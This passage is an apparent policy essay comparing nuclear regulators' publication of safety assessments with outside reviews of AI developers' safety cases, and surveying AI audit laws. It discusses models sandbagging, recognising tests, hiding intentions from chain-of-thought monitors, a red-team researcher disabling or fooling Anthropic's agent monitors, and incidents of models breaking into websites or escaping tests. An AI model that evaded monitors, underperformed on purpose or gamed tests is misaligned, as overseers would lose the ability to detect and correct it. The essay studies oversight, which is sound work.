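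In *State of the Art Transparency*, an introduction to a collection of studies, Löfstedt and Wardman (2016) report that general practitioners and specialists thought it a bad idea to release safety information before regulators had investigated it. But these doctors knew little about how regulators assess the safety of medicines, so they may not have considered that outsiders can contribute to an investigation, as the hydrogen critics did in Belgium.

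Regulators have done little to test their expectations about publication. Balog-Way and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the European Medicines Agency had surveyed its closest stakeholders but had not studied public trust in the system or the effect of its openness policies.

### Trust in Britain's nuclear regulator

The available evidence on ONR comes mostly from people who already deal with it. ONR regularly surveys licensees, government and other stakeholders, and publishes the results. In the 2022 draft policy, it said it would use these surveys to measure how well the policy was working, but would only "consider" surveying the general public's views.

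Licensees' opinions are an awkward measure of trust in a safety regulator. A company may respect ONR because its inspectors are competent, or like it because they are easy to satisfy. A rise in approval could therefore mean that the regulator had improved or weakened.

Parliament created ONR as an independent body under the Energy Act 2013, partly to increase industry and public confidence in nuclear regulation. *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), a review by BEIS, the government department then responsible for energy, concluded that the Act was meeting its objectives. The reviewers relied on documents, discussions with ONR and interviews with over 40 outside stakeholders, and they mention no survey of the public in describing their methods. They may well be right that ONR is effective and respected for its technical ability, but the interviews are poor evidence of what people living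 near a reactor think.

Even a good public survey would not show that publication had raised trust. The Act was supposed to make the regulator more independent, better resourced and more transparent, and ONR grew from 320 to 402 full-time equivalent regulatory specialists between April 2015 and November 2021. If public confidence had risen over those years, any of these changes could have been the cause.

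Grimmelikhuijsen points out in *Linking Transparency, Knowledge and Citizen Trust in Government* that a single survey also cannot separate cause from effect, because it measures everything at one moment. For example, *Operationalizing transparency regarding the use of health data for research* reports that people who knew more about how researchers use health data also trusted researchers more. Knowledge may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted researchers may have paid more attention to them.

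ONR could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen residents near a nuclear site the full assessment, a short summary or nothing, then asking them all the same questions. It should include one assessment that found serious shortfalls and one that found none. This would show whether readers could tell the difference, which is more useful to know than whether their average opinion had improved.

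### Could trust make a regulator tougher?

The best reason to think trust improves scrutiny is that a regulator may need public support to refuse a powerful company. Suppose ONR wants to keep a reactor shut during a winter when electricity is scarce. The operator is losing money, and ministers are worried about power cuts. BEIS explains that ministers are not responsible for ONR's regulatory decisions but are ultimately accountable for its performance and continued existence. They could not order ONR to let the reactor restart, but they could cause problems for it later. They would probably hesitate if voters trusted ONR.

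Public trust helps a regulator in a dispute only if people know who the regulator is and take its side. Residents may trust the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in general and still want a reactor kept running because it employs their neighbours. People who distrust the operator might support a refusal without having any opinion of ONR.

Trust could also reduce outside pressure. Balog-Way and colleagues cite four 2005 case studies by Löfstedt, which found that people who trust the authorities tend to see less risk. Other research suggests that the strength of this link depends on context, including how much people know about the hazard. Where the link holds, people who trust the regulator will have less reason to read its assessments or pay an expert to check them. The critics who have studied safety cases most closely, such as Bogaerts and Macdonald in Belgium, did so because they doubted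 the official conclusions.

A regulator that fears losing trust may also hide its doubts. In the experiments, Korean students rated their government's competence lower after reading a balanced account of its policy or learning of bad results. Good results raised their ratings of its honesty from 1.81 to 2.42, though the groups were too small for the increase to be statistically significant. A regulator judged by its trust score may therefore find that publishing good news is the easiest way to raise it.

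Well-meaning people can put building trust ahead of full disclosure. *Moving from trust to trustworthiness* describes a workshop on the use of Scottish health data, where many participants considered openness crucial for public trust. Most also wanted public engagement to concentrate on "promoting the success stories", though they opposed spin. ONR's draft policy aims to "speak with one voice and one identity, so we build recognition and trust". That is sensible if it prevents contradictory advice in an emergency, but it would be harmful if it kept a specialist's unresolved objection out of an assessment.

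There is little direct evidence on either effect. None of the trust studies measured whether a trusted regulator refuses more safety cases or finds more faults, and none tracked whether a regulator concealed doubts to protect its reputation. The closest example is the allegation that NRC staff hid information to avoid embarrassment, which is a similar motive.

Publishing may also fail to win regulators the public's trust. Way and Löfstedt's *Comparing transparency policies at EFSA and EMA* found that critics repeatedly accused Europe's food and medicines agencies of not being transparent enough, although both had been committed to transparency for 15 to 20 years. Some people may want a different kind of openness. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Including local stakeholder participation in the regulatory mission* (2025) reports that Swedish stakeholders want open discussion with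 the regulator as well as a chance to send written comments. A published assessment can inform that discussion, but stakeholders would still need the regulator to answer their questions.

Publication can still improve scrutiny without making anyone more trusting, as it seems to have done with American bank orders, which frightened depositors.

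## What have published reviews of AI safety cases shown?

Some companies that build advanced AI models now publish documents that closely resemble safety cases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its versions risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers four kinds of catastrophe: sabotage, automated research, chemical weapons and biological weapons. In sabotage, an AI model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. In automated research, AI speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power or helps AI systems with dangerous goals to cause harm. For each of the four, Anthropic describes the threat, gives its evidence, lists its safeguards and rates the risk. It rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

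An ONR inspector would recognise the format of Anthropic's report, but nobody outside the company has to accept it. Anthropic writes the argument, judges it and releases the model. Most published reviews of AI safety cases have come from outside organisations with no legal power to demand documents or delay a release. The most active is METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do.

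### Anthropic's pilot report

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial version of its risk report, arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. The argument rested mainly on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic also considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model planting a hidden weakness in code or corrupting the data used to train its successor.

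Anthropic gave METR a draft of its sabotage risk report on 20 August, including the passages it planned to redact. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that the reviewers also read a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and could talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. To check whether the answers were honest, it then asked to interview employees who had not seen them. METR had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account broadly matched Anthropic's answers.

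A question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Claude models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic monitors this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide bad intentions while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that training had penalised Opus 4's chain of thought only a negligible amount. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible. Readers of the public report could not have caught this, because the evidence was in Anthropic's internal records.

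METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 was low, but thought some of Anthropic's reasoning was overconfident. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to hide bad motives, or to recognise tests, without writing down any such reasoning. This would weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model had no dangerous goals, which came largely from tests. METR was reassured mostly by Opus 4's limited abilities.

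The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of those 12 were new, so more than half of the original 23 were removed. Anthropic had rewritten some passages and settled other points in conversation. These changes were made privately, before either document was published. The prospect of publication may still have helped, because Anthropic knew that METR would make any unfixed issues public, but we can't tell from the review how much.

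METR also reviewed the redactions, which helps readers who cannot see the missing text. Anthropic (2025) had removed material that could help people misuse its models or that was commercially sensitive. METR checked whether the cuts were small, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they hid anything that affected its disagreements. It found them justified on balance and confirmed that the public version marked each one. The only redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with the reviewers. But METR could not directly verify the computing estimates, so readers who relied on its review were also relying partly on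 Anthropic's word.

Anthropic could read the review before publication because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic made no changes, and METR says the check did not affect its conclusions or tone.

### Claude Opus 4.6

METR (2026) reviewed a second sabotage report in March, on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had planned to publish it shortly after launching the model, so the public was already using Opus 4.6 when METR began its review.

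METR again saw the unredacted text and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main worry was again that the model might recognise tests and pass them by behaving well only when tested. METR pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident if people had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

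Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not have them when it decided to release the model.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's third review, published on 8 May 2026, was the most critical. It covered only the automated research part of Anthropic's February report, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of its entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the tests Anthropic used to measure this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

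The most important question Anthropic asked 16 people was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that five had at first given an answer other than "no". Anthropic contacted them, and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no".

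Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Anyone who misread the question and gave a reassuring answer would have gone uncorrected, so the follow-up could only move the total toward lower risk. METR classed this as a minor problem. The summaries it saw gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

METR considered the range of possible answers a more serious flaw. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 people could have put the chance at 40% and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. Estimates of 40% would hardly support a "very low" rating. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, because one heading asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". After its earlier trials with software developers, METR doubted that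 people accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

METR also found a gap in the argument itself, which a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic had tried to show that AI could not fully automate research. But if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously, with many of the same dangers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating any important field. Under ONR's colour ratings, a submission whose conclusion the assessor accepts but whose evidence it finds inadequate would probably be amber at best.

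By then the conclusion was also partly out of date, because Anthropic had built a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the company's February report nor METR's review covered.

### Two versions of the same review

METR published two versions of the May review. The original, which METR recommends reading, assesses Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will make the changes METR expected, including correcting the description of the missing answer. In March, METR had also reviewed the sabotage report both as it first arrived and as Anthropic had revised it.

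If only the updated review were public, a company could make its first draft look better than it was by fixing whatever the reviewers found. The main text of the updated review lists no problems with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and only the appendix mentions that there had been one. Dallas similarly tells ONR's inspectors to rate a submission as it arrived. Keeping both versions public also shows which faults the company was willing to fix. METR expected changes that would remove one significant issue and one minor one. The criticisms of the survey's wording, size and range of answers appear in both versions.

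It is unclear whether Anthropic made the correction. METR promised a further review if the changes affected its opinions, but on 13 May it still described the changes as expected. A regulator would normally keep a public or internal list of such promises and mark them off, as ONR did at Devonport.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least basic situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. It tested Gemini on tasks designed to measure these abilities and concluded that the model fell short.

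*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepMind's argument as safety engineers would examine one from another hazardous industry. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

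Many of the reviewers' objections concern things the safety case leaves out. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses. DeepMind also described the case as covering "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether the system under assessment was the model alone or the model with its tools and memory, or what change in Gemini's behaviour would invalidate the case. They were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision.

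Their strongest objection is to the first step of the argument. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe damage inside a company, so an AI model under similar oversight would need the same skill to do such damage. The reviewers replied that people have done enormous damage by accident, without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a bad software change at Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

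Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and DeepMind might not count either incident as severe, since it has elsewhere defined severe harm as enough to "significantly harm humanity". But the CrowdStrike example seriously weakens the argument. A scheming model would not need to be highly skilled at concealment if it could reach a system where one bad change does that much harm, particularly if the change looked like an honest mistake.

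The reviewers also thought that DeepMind's tests supported less than it claimed. They considered the results moderately good evidence that Gemini did badly on the tasks tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's document by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a hazardous system, although it may have been only an exploratory research paper. Most early AI safety cases would probably fail that standard, and the reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field. They also praise DeepMind for setting out its reasoning more explicitly than most developers do.

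The reviewers tried to keep their criticism constructive because they worried that publishing it might discourage developers from sharing their safety cases. By publishing a detailed argument, DeepMind drew four person-months of public criticism that a company publishing nothing would have avoided. The reviewers do not say whether DeepMind revised its case.

The reviewers also lost time because they lacked contact with DeepMind. They did their own analysis of how Gemini could cause harm, partly because DeepMind had not published one. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents, as an ONR inspector can.

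### A tester inside the company

METR's reviews and the DeepMind review mostly examined written arguments. METR went further in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, which covered four AI companies. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems. The researcher acted as a misbehaving AI model and tried to get past the software Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

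The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors can read a model's written reasoning and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

This review was more like inspecting a plant than reading a safety case, and it found weaknesses that Anthropic's documents probably would not have revealed. Some have since been fixed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. But METR's reassurance depends on models writing their plans down where the monitors can see them, and METR had argued the previous October that Opus 4 might not need to. The more a model can work out without writing, the less of its planning the monitors can see.

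### The August report had no outside review

Anthropic published its next full risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risks, covers external review, including how to select reviewers and what access to give them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, can request such a review. It did not request one of the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz thought the Trust should request one next time.

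Anthropic gave one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review, which took 24 minutes, called one section too reassuring and noted that a system for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an informative incident when it could have published an outline. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but released the report without fully addressing them, citing a lack of time.

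Publishing the review was commendable, and the model may have had wider access to internal records than METR had in 2025. But Anthropic built the model and chose its instructions. For the pilot report, METR read the redacted passages and told readers whether the redactions were reasonable. In August, readers had to rely on Anthropic's own model for the judgment that one redaction was unreasonable.

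Anthropic was franker in this report than in February's. It disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons had not worked on the platforms its contractors used. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with the models. Anthropic searched these records and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its February rating for one of the weapons risks from "very low" to "low" because it had not considered those platforms at the time.

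The most important known correction to the February report came from Anthropic, in a part of the report that METR had not examined, because its May review did not cover the two sections on weapons. A published review can give readers too much confidence in a long document if they don't notice how little of it the reviewers examined.

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that models pursue harmful goals of their own, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had broken into real websites during tests, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. In its October 2025 review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that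 claims to have found none would carry more weight. The delay suggests that this was good advice, and it weakens arguments, including METR's own in March, that rely partly on nobody having reported a serious problem.

### Consent and timing

Every METR review depended on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review, but it did not do so or redact anything. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would probably have been noticed. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. Even without a veto, a reviewer that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict in all three reviews, which may simply mean the verdicts were right. METR was blunt about the evidence in the May review, which suggests it was not holding back much.

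The reviewed companies are also a select group, because Anthropic asked for criticism and DeepMind published an argument detailed enough to attract it. Companies with weaker cases have more reason to keep them private, so the faults identified in these reviews may be milder than those in unpublished cases.

The reviews also came too late to affect the release of the models they covered.

| Argument under review | Model released | Review published | Reviewers saw unpublished evidence |
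|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, sabotage | May 2025 | October 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage | February 2026 | March 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research | February 2026 | May 2026 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, scheming | By June 2025 | April 2026 | No |

METR tests some models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but testing a model's abilities is different from reviewing the company's argument that the model is safe. No published review is known to have stopped or delayed a release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release one of its most capable models, but nothing connects the decision to an outside reviewer. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release.

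Anthropic's record is mixed evidence on whether criticism makes companies less open. Three months after METR's harshest review, it published a 186-page report full of embarrassing details that, in Mowshowitz's view, it did not have to disclose. But nobody outside the company reviewed that report before it came out. The reason may be ordinary, such as the time a review takes, since METR's May review took about nine weeks. Still, Anthropic was free to publish without METR's review, whereas a reactor operator can't skip ONR's assessment for lack of time.

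## How should reviews of AI safety cases be published?

Anthropic could publish its August risk report without an outside review because no law required one. The European Union and three American states now have laws on advanced AI, and several governments want to go further. Most of these laws require developers to publish their own documents. Only Illinois will require them to publish what an outside reviewer wrote, starting in 2028. The auditors will mainly check whether a company has followed its own procedures.

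### What developers must publish

The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A company that signs the code sends a safety report on each model, with any available reports from outside evaluators, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company publishes only a summary without the sensitive passages, as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Neither the Act nor the code obliges the AI Office to publish its own view. The code also asks companies to keep technical documentation on their models. It recommends publishing this documentation but does not require it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview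 of the Code of Practice*.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. "Frontier Governance Framework" (OpenAI, 2026), written in response to this law and the EU code, explains how OpenAI's practices match the new requirements. With each new model, SB 53 also requires developers to summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could therefore truthfully report that an outside organisation had spent three weeks on a model without adding that the organisation thought the safety case was weak.

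New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the stricter original bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors and report to the attorney general every year. Similarly, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required outside audits. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026) describes SB 53 as the compromise that followed, with transparency in place of regulatory control.

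### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied with the law, any important departures from it, and the company's internal controls. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, list the staff involved, and be signed by the lead auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, so readers can check the company's account against the auditor's.

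An audit could miss weak arguments, because the law mostly requires a company to write a framework for managing risk and follow it. An auditor could confirm that the company ran every test it had promised without asking whether those tests supported its conclusion. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, which METR criticised severely, might pass such an audit. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an ambitious auditor could challenge a risk assessment on those grounds. But it exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, which would probably cover most overconfident arguments.

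The company also decides what to redact. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the removed text for five years. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company may require the auditor to read it on company premises and take no notes. The state's right of access covers only the redacted report. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider able to judge whether the company redacted too much, but the law does not explicitly require the audit report to include that judgement.

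An annual audit will also come late for most models. Suppose a company releases models at a steady rate throughout the year, its auditor reports on the last day, and the company takes the full 30 days to publish. The average model will have been in use for about seven months before the public can read the audit.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws that regulate reviewers. Under SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), the state will designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Each organisation must report annually to a state agency and the legislature on its methods, and on any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. These reports would help readers decide how much to trust a reviewer, but the law does not require developers to hire one or publish the reviewer's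 findings.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a requirement that auditors give the audited company a report, but mentions no requirement to share it with anyone else.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to bring forward work on both laws, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations' systems. The criteria for verification organisations are now due by May 2027 and the main work on the register by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked for advice on whether to require developers to host an independent verifier on site and have their safety filings independently verified (Random Length News' *Newsom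 Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026)).

### What governments proposed in November 2026

On 18 November, Newsom's four expert advisers recommended that California license AI auditors, require AI companies to undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and give the state power to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they also want the state to consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Assigning auditors would reduce that pressure more directly than publishing their reports, because a company could not replace a harsh auditor with a gentler one. Neither CalMatters nor the announcement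 in Random Length News mentions a duty to publish the auditors' findings.

On the same day, a committee of British MPs published *Guardrails for Growth*, which calls for an AI safety law and a new regulator. Its proposals are the closest to nuclear licensing. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, the regulator could demand independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit a release. The committee thinks the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits on AI and on what evidence. That is a good argument for publishing the regulator's assessments, but SCL's summary doesn't mention a requirement to publish them.

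Australia's government had announced its own plan on 10 November, which also included a new regulator. Companies would have to publish their safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation of their models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the government has not yet said what the evaluations would involve or how it would protect commercially sensitive information. A parliamentary committee had also recommended limiting how officials could use information that companies volunteer about security incidents. That would address the fear of being punished for honesty, which is separate from the fear of publicity. The committee's full report was due by 30 November.

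| Rule or proposal | Status | What the developer publishes | What happens to an outside reviewer's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | In force; the code is voluntary | A summary of its safety report, where necessary | The developer includes them in its report to the AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | In force | A framework and its own summaries | No review required |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Nothing new | The auditor reports to the audited company |
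| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | No review required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | A framework, its own summaries and an audit summary | The developer publishes a redacted copy |
| California recommendations | Proposal | Existing duties under SB 53 | Review required; no stated duty to publish |
| *Guardrails for Growth* | Proposal | Not specified | Review required; no stated duty to publish |
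| Australian plan | Proposal | A framework | Developers must allow evaluation; no stated duty to publish |

### What companies left out about rejected drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug can go on sale, has tested whether a company's summary of a review is enough. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the problems. For many years it kept these letters confidential, and the public learned about them mainly from the companies.

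Peter Lurie and colleagues could read the letters because they worked at the FDA. In a 2015 study in the *BMJ*, they compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The companies announced nothing after 11 of the letters, and after another 13 they issued press releases that contained none of the FDA's points. Altogether, the press releases included 93 of the 687 points the letters made about the drugs, or 14%.

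Some of the omissions were serious. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, but only 19 of the press releases mentioned it. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned this.

The 14% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it counts a small point about manufacturing the same as a death. A press release is also a short document for investors, and some AI developers publish much more. But a company has the same reason to leave bad news out of a longer document, and readers cannot notice the omission without seeing the original. Laws against misleading statements help only if somebody who has read the original complains.

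In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of its letters, all about drugs it had since approved. That September it added 89 more and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets and personal information before publishing.

This change also offers a good way to test whether reviewers write more defensively when they expect publication. FDA staff expected the older letters to stay private, but they now write knowing that the public will read them. Researchers could remove the dates from a mix of old and new letters and ask independent specialists how clearly each one explains what was wrong with the application. They would need to compare letters about similar kinds of drug, because the FDA's standards and the applications also change over time.

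### How AI differs from nuclear power

Developers sometimes release AI models only weeks apart, much faster than companies build reactors. METR's May review of Anthropic was partly out of date when it appeared.

One solution is to assess what changes with each model separately from what stays the same. A company may use the same monitoring software and security procedures for a series of models. The reviewer could publish a thorough assessment of those once or twice a year, and a short update on each new model. An on-site verifier, as Newsom suggested, would already know the company's systems when a new model arrived.

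Even a review published on the day of release may be too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company sees full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour.

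If a model can do damage during training, somebody needs to examine its safety case while the model is still secret. The company would have good commercial reasons not to publish that review immediately, but those reasons would largely disappear once it released the model. A rule could let the company delay publication until then, with a deadline of, say, six months if it never released the model. Without a deadline, the public might learn nothing about the most dangerous models, because companies are least likely to release them.

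Qualified reviewers are also scarce. BSA, a software industry group, raised this problem in its objections to SB 813, arguing that the credibility of any verification system depends on the quality of the organisations doing the work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, illustrates how small the field is. One of its 13 authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic. Another now works for the California office that receives companies' incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI. None of this is improper, but a reviewer might hesitate to embarrass a possible future employer.

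When specialists are scarce, publishing reviews is more valuable in one respect, because it lets a specialist at one organisation check the work of another. The shortage also makes specialists' time more expensive, so a government that wants useful criticism may have to pay for it.

The other difference is who could misuse the details. Someone who learned about a weakness in a reactor would still have to get near it or attack something it depends on, whereas someone who learned how to get past an AI model's safeguards might only need an account. A detailed description of a dangerous ability could also help people look for it in other models. If a company publishes its tests, they may end up in the training data for its later models, which might then recognise them.

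A company can sometimes fix a software safeguard within days, so a detail that is dangerous to publish now may be harmless a month later. A reviewer could therefore set a date for reconsidering each redaction. This wouldn't work for models people have already downloaded, because the company cannot make them install the fix.

### How much should outsiders see?

Supporters of full publication want the public to see the whole review and the whole safety case, except for passages that would clearly help someone cause harm. Their best evidence is the hydrogen dispute in Belgium, where critics needed the company's own argument as well as the regulator's opinion of it. Full publication would also let developers learn from each other's mistakes. But if the review is voluntary, a company that dislikes these terms can refuse to be reviewed or write a vaguer safety case. Someone would also have to decide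 which passages are too dangerous to publish.

A compromise is to publish a summary and show the rest to selected outsiders under conditions. METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports worked roughly like this, although METR published its full reasoning as well as a summary. The outsiders can examine test results and internal records that no company would publish, and can judge the redactions. However, the company may choose the outsiders, and everyone else has to trust them. Publishing only a summary makes this worse, because critics cannot follow the reasoning.

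Reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case advised developers to say what they have withheld and what role it plays in the argument. Readers can then judge how much a redaction matters, which they cannot do if it is marked only "commercially sensitive". If a developer withholds one of ten test results that point the same way, readers lose little. If the whole conclusion depends on the withheld result, the public argument cannot stand alone.

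Others would have companies report confidentially to the government and tell the public little. This is the fastest arrangement, and officials could demand information that no company would publish. Companies may also be franker, especially about embarrassing accidents. Illinois already makes large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and lets only officials who need the summaries see them. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials read the reports or act on them. The NRC's handling of the dam above the Oconee nuclear station is a discouraging precedent, because its engineers understood the danger and the agency still delayed for years.

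The choice depends mainly on how much of a review is both useful to outside readers and dangerous to publish. The published AI reviews suggest that fairly little is. METR's most damaging criticism of Anthropic's survey concerned the range of answers offered to employees, and the strongest objection to DeepMind's safety case was that people cause enormous damage by accident. Neither criticism would help anyone misuse a model. Details of how a tester got past a particular monitor might help, but outside readers rarely need them to judge whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence.

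A reasonable arrangement would therefore be to publish the reviewer's reasoning in full, show the dangerous details to the government and a few independent specialists, and keep private the conversations in which employees speculate about what went wrong. This would take more work than any of the alternatives, because the reviewer would have to write for several audiences.

### An invented review

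Suppose a company called Alder has built a model, Alder 3, that writes software for its staff. Alder's safety case argues that the model could not do serious damage by sabotaging that software, mainly because a monitoring program would catch the sabotage. Alder's staff staged 200 attempts at sabotage, and the monitor caught 188 (94%).

Alder hires four reviewers from a non-profit. They stage 50 sabotage attempts of their own, and the monitor catches 34, or 68%. They find that the monitor covers only three-quarters of the model's work. If sabotage is equally likely in any part of that work, the chance of catching an attempt is 0.75 × 0.68, or 51%. Three of the reviewers still agree with Alder that the risk is low, because Alder 3 usually fails at long, complicated tasks.

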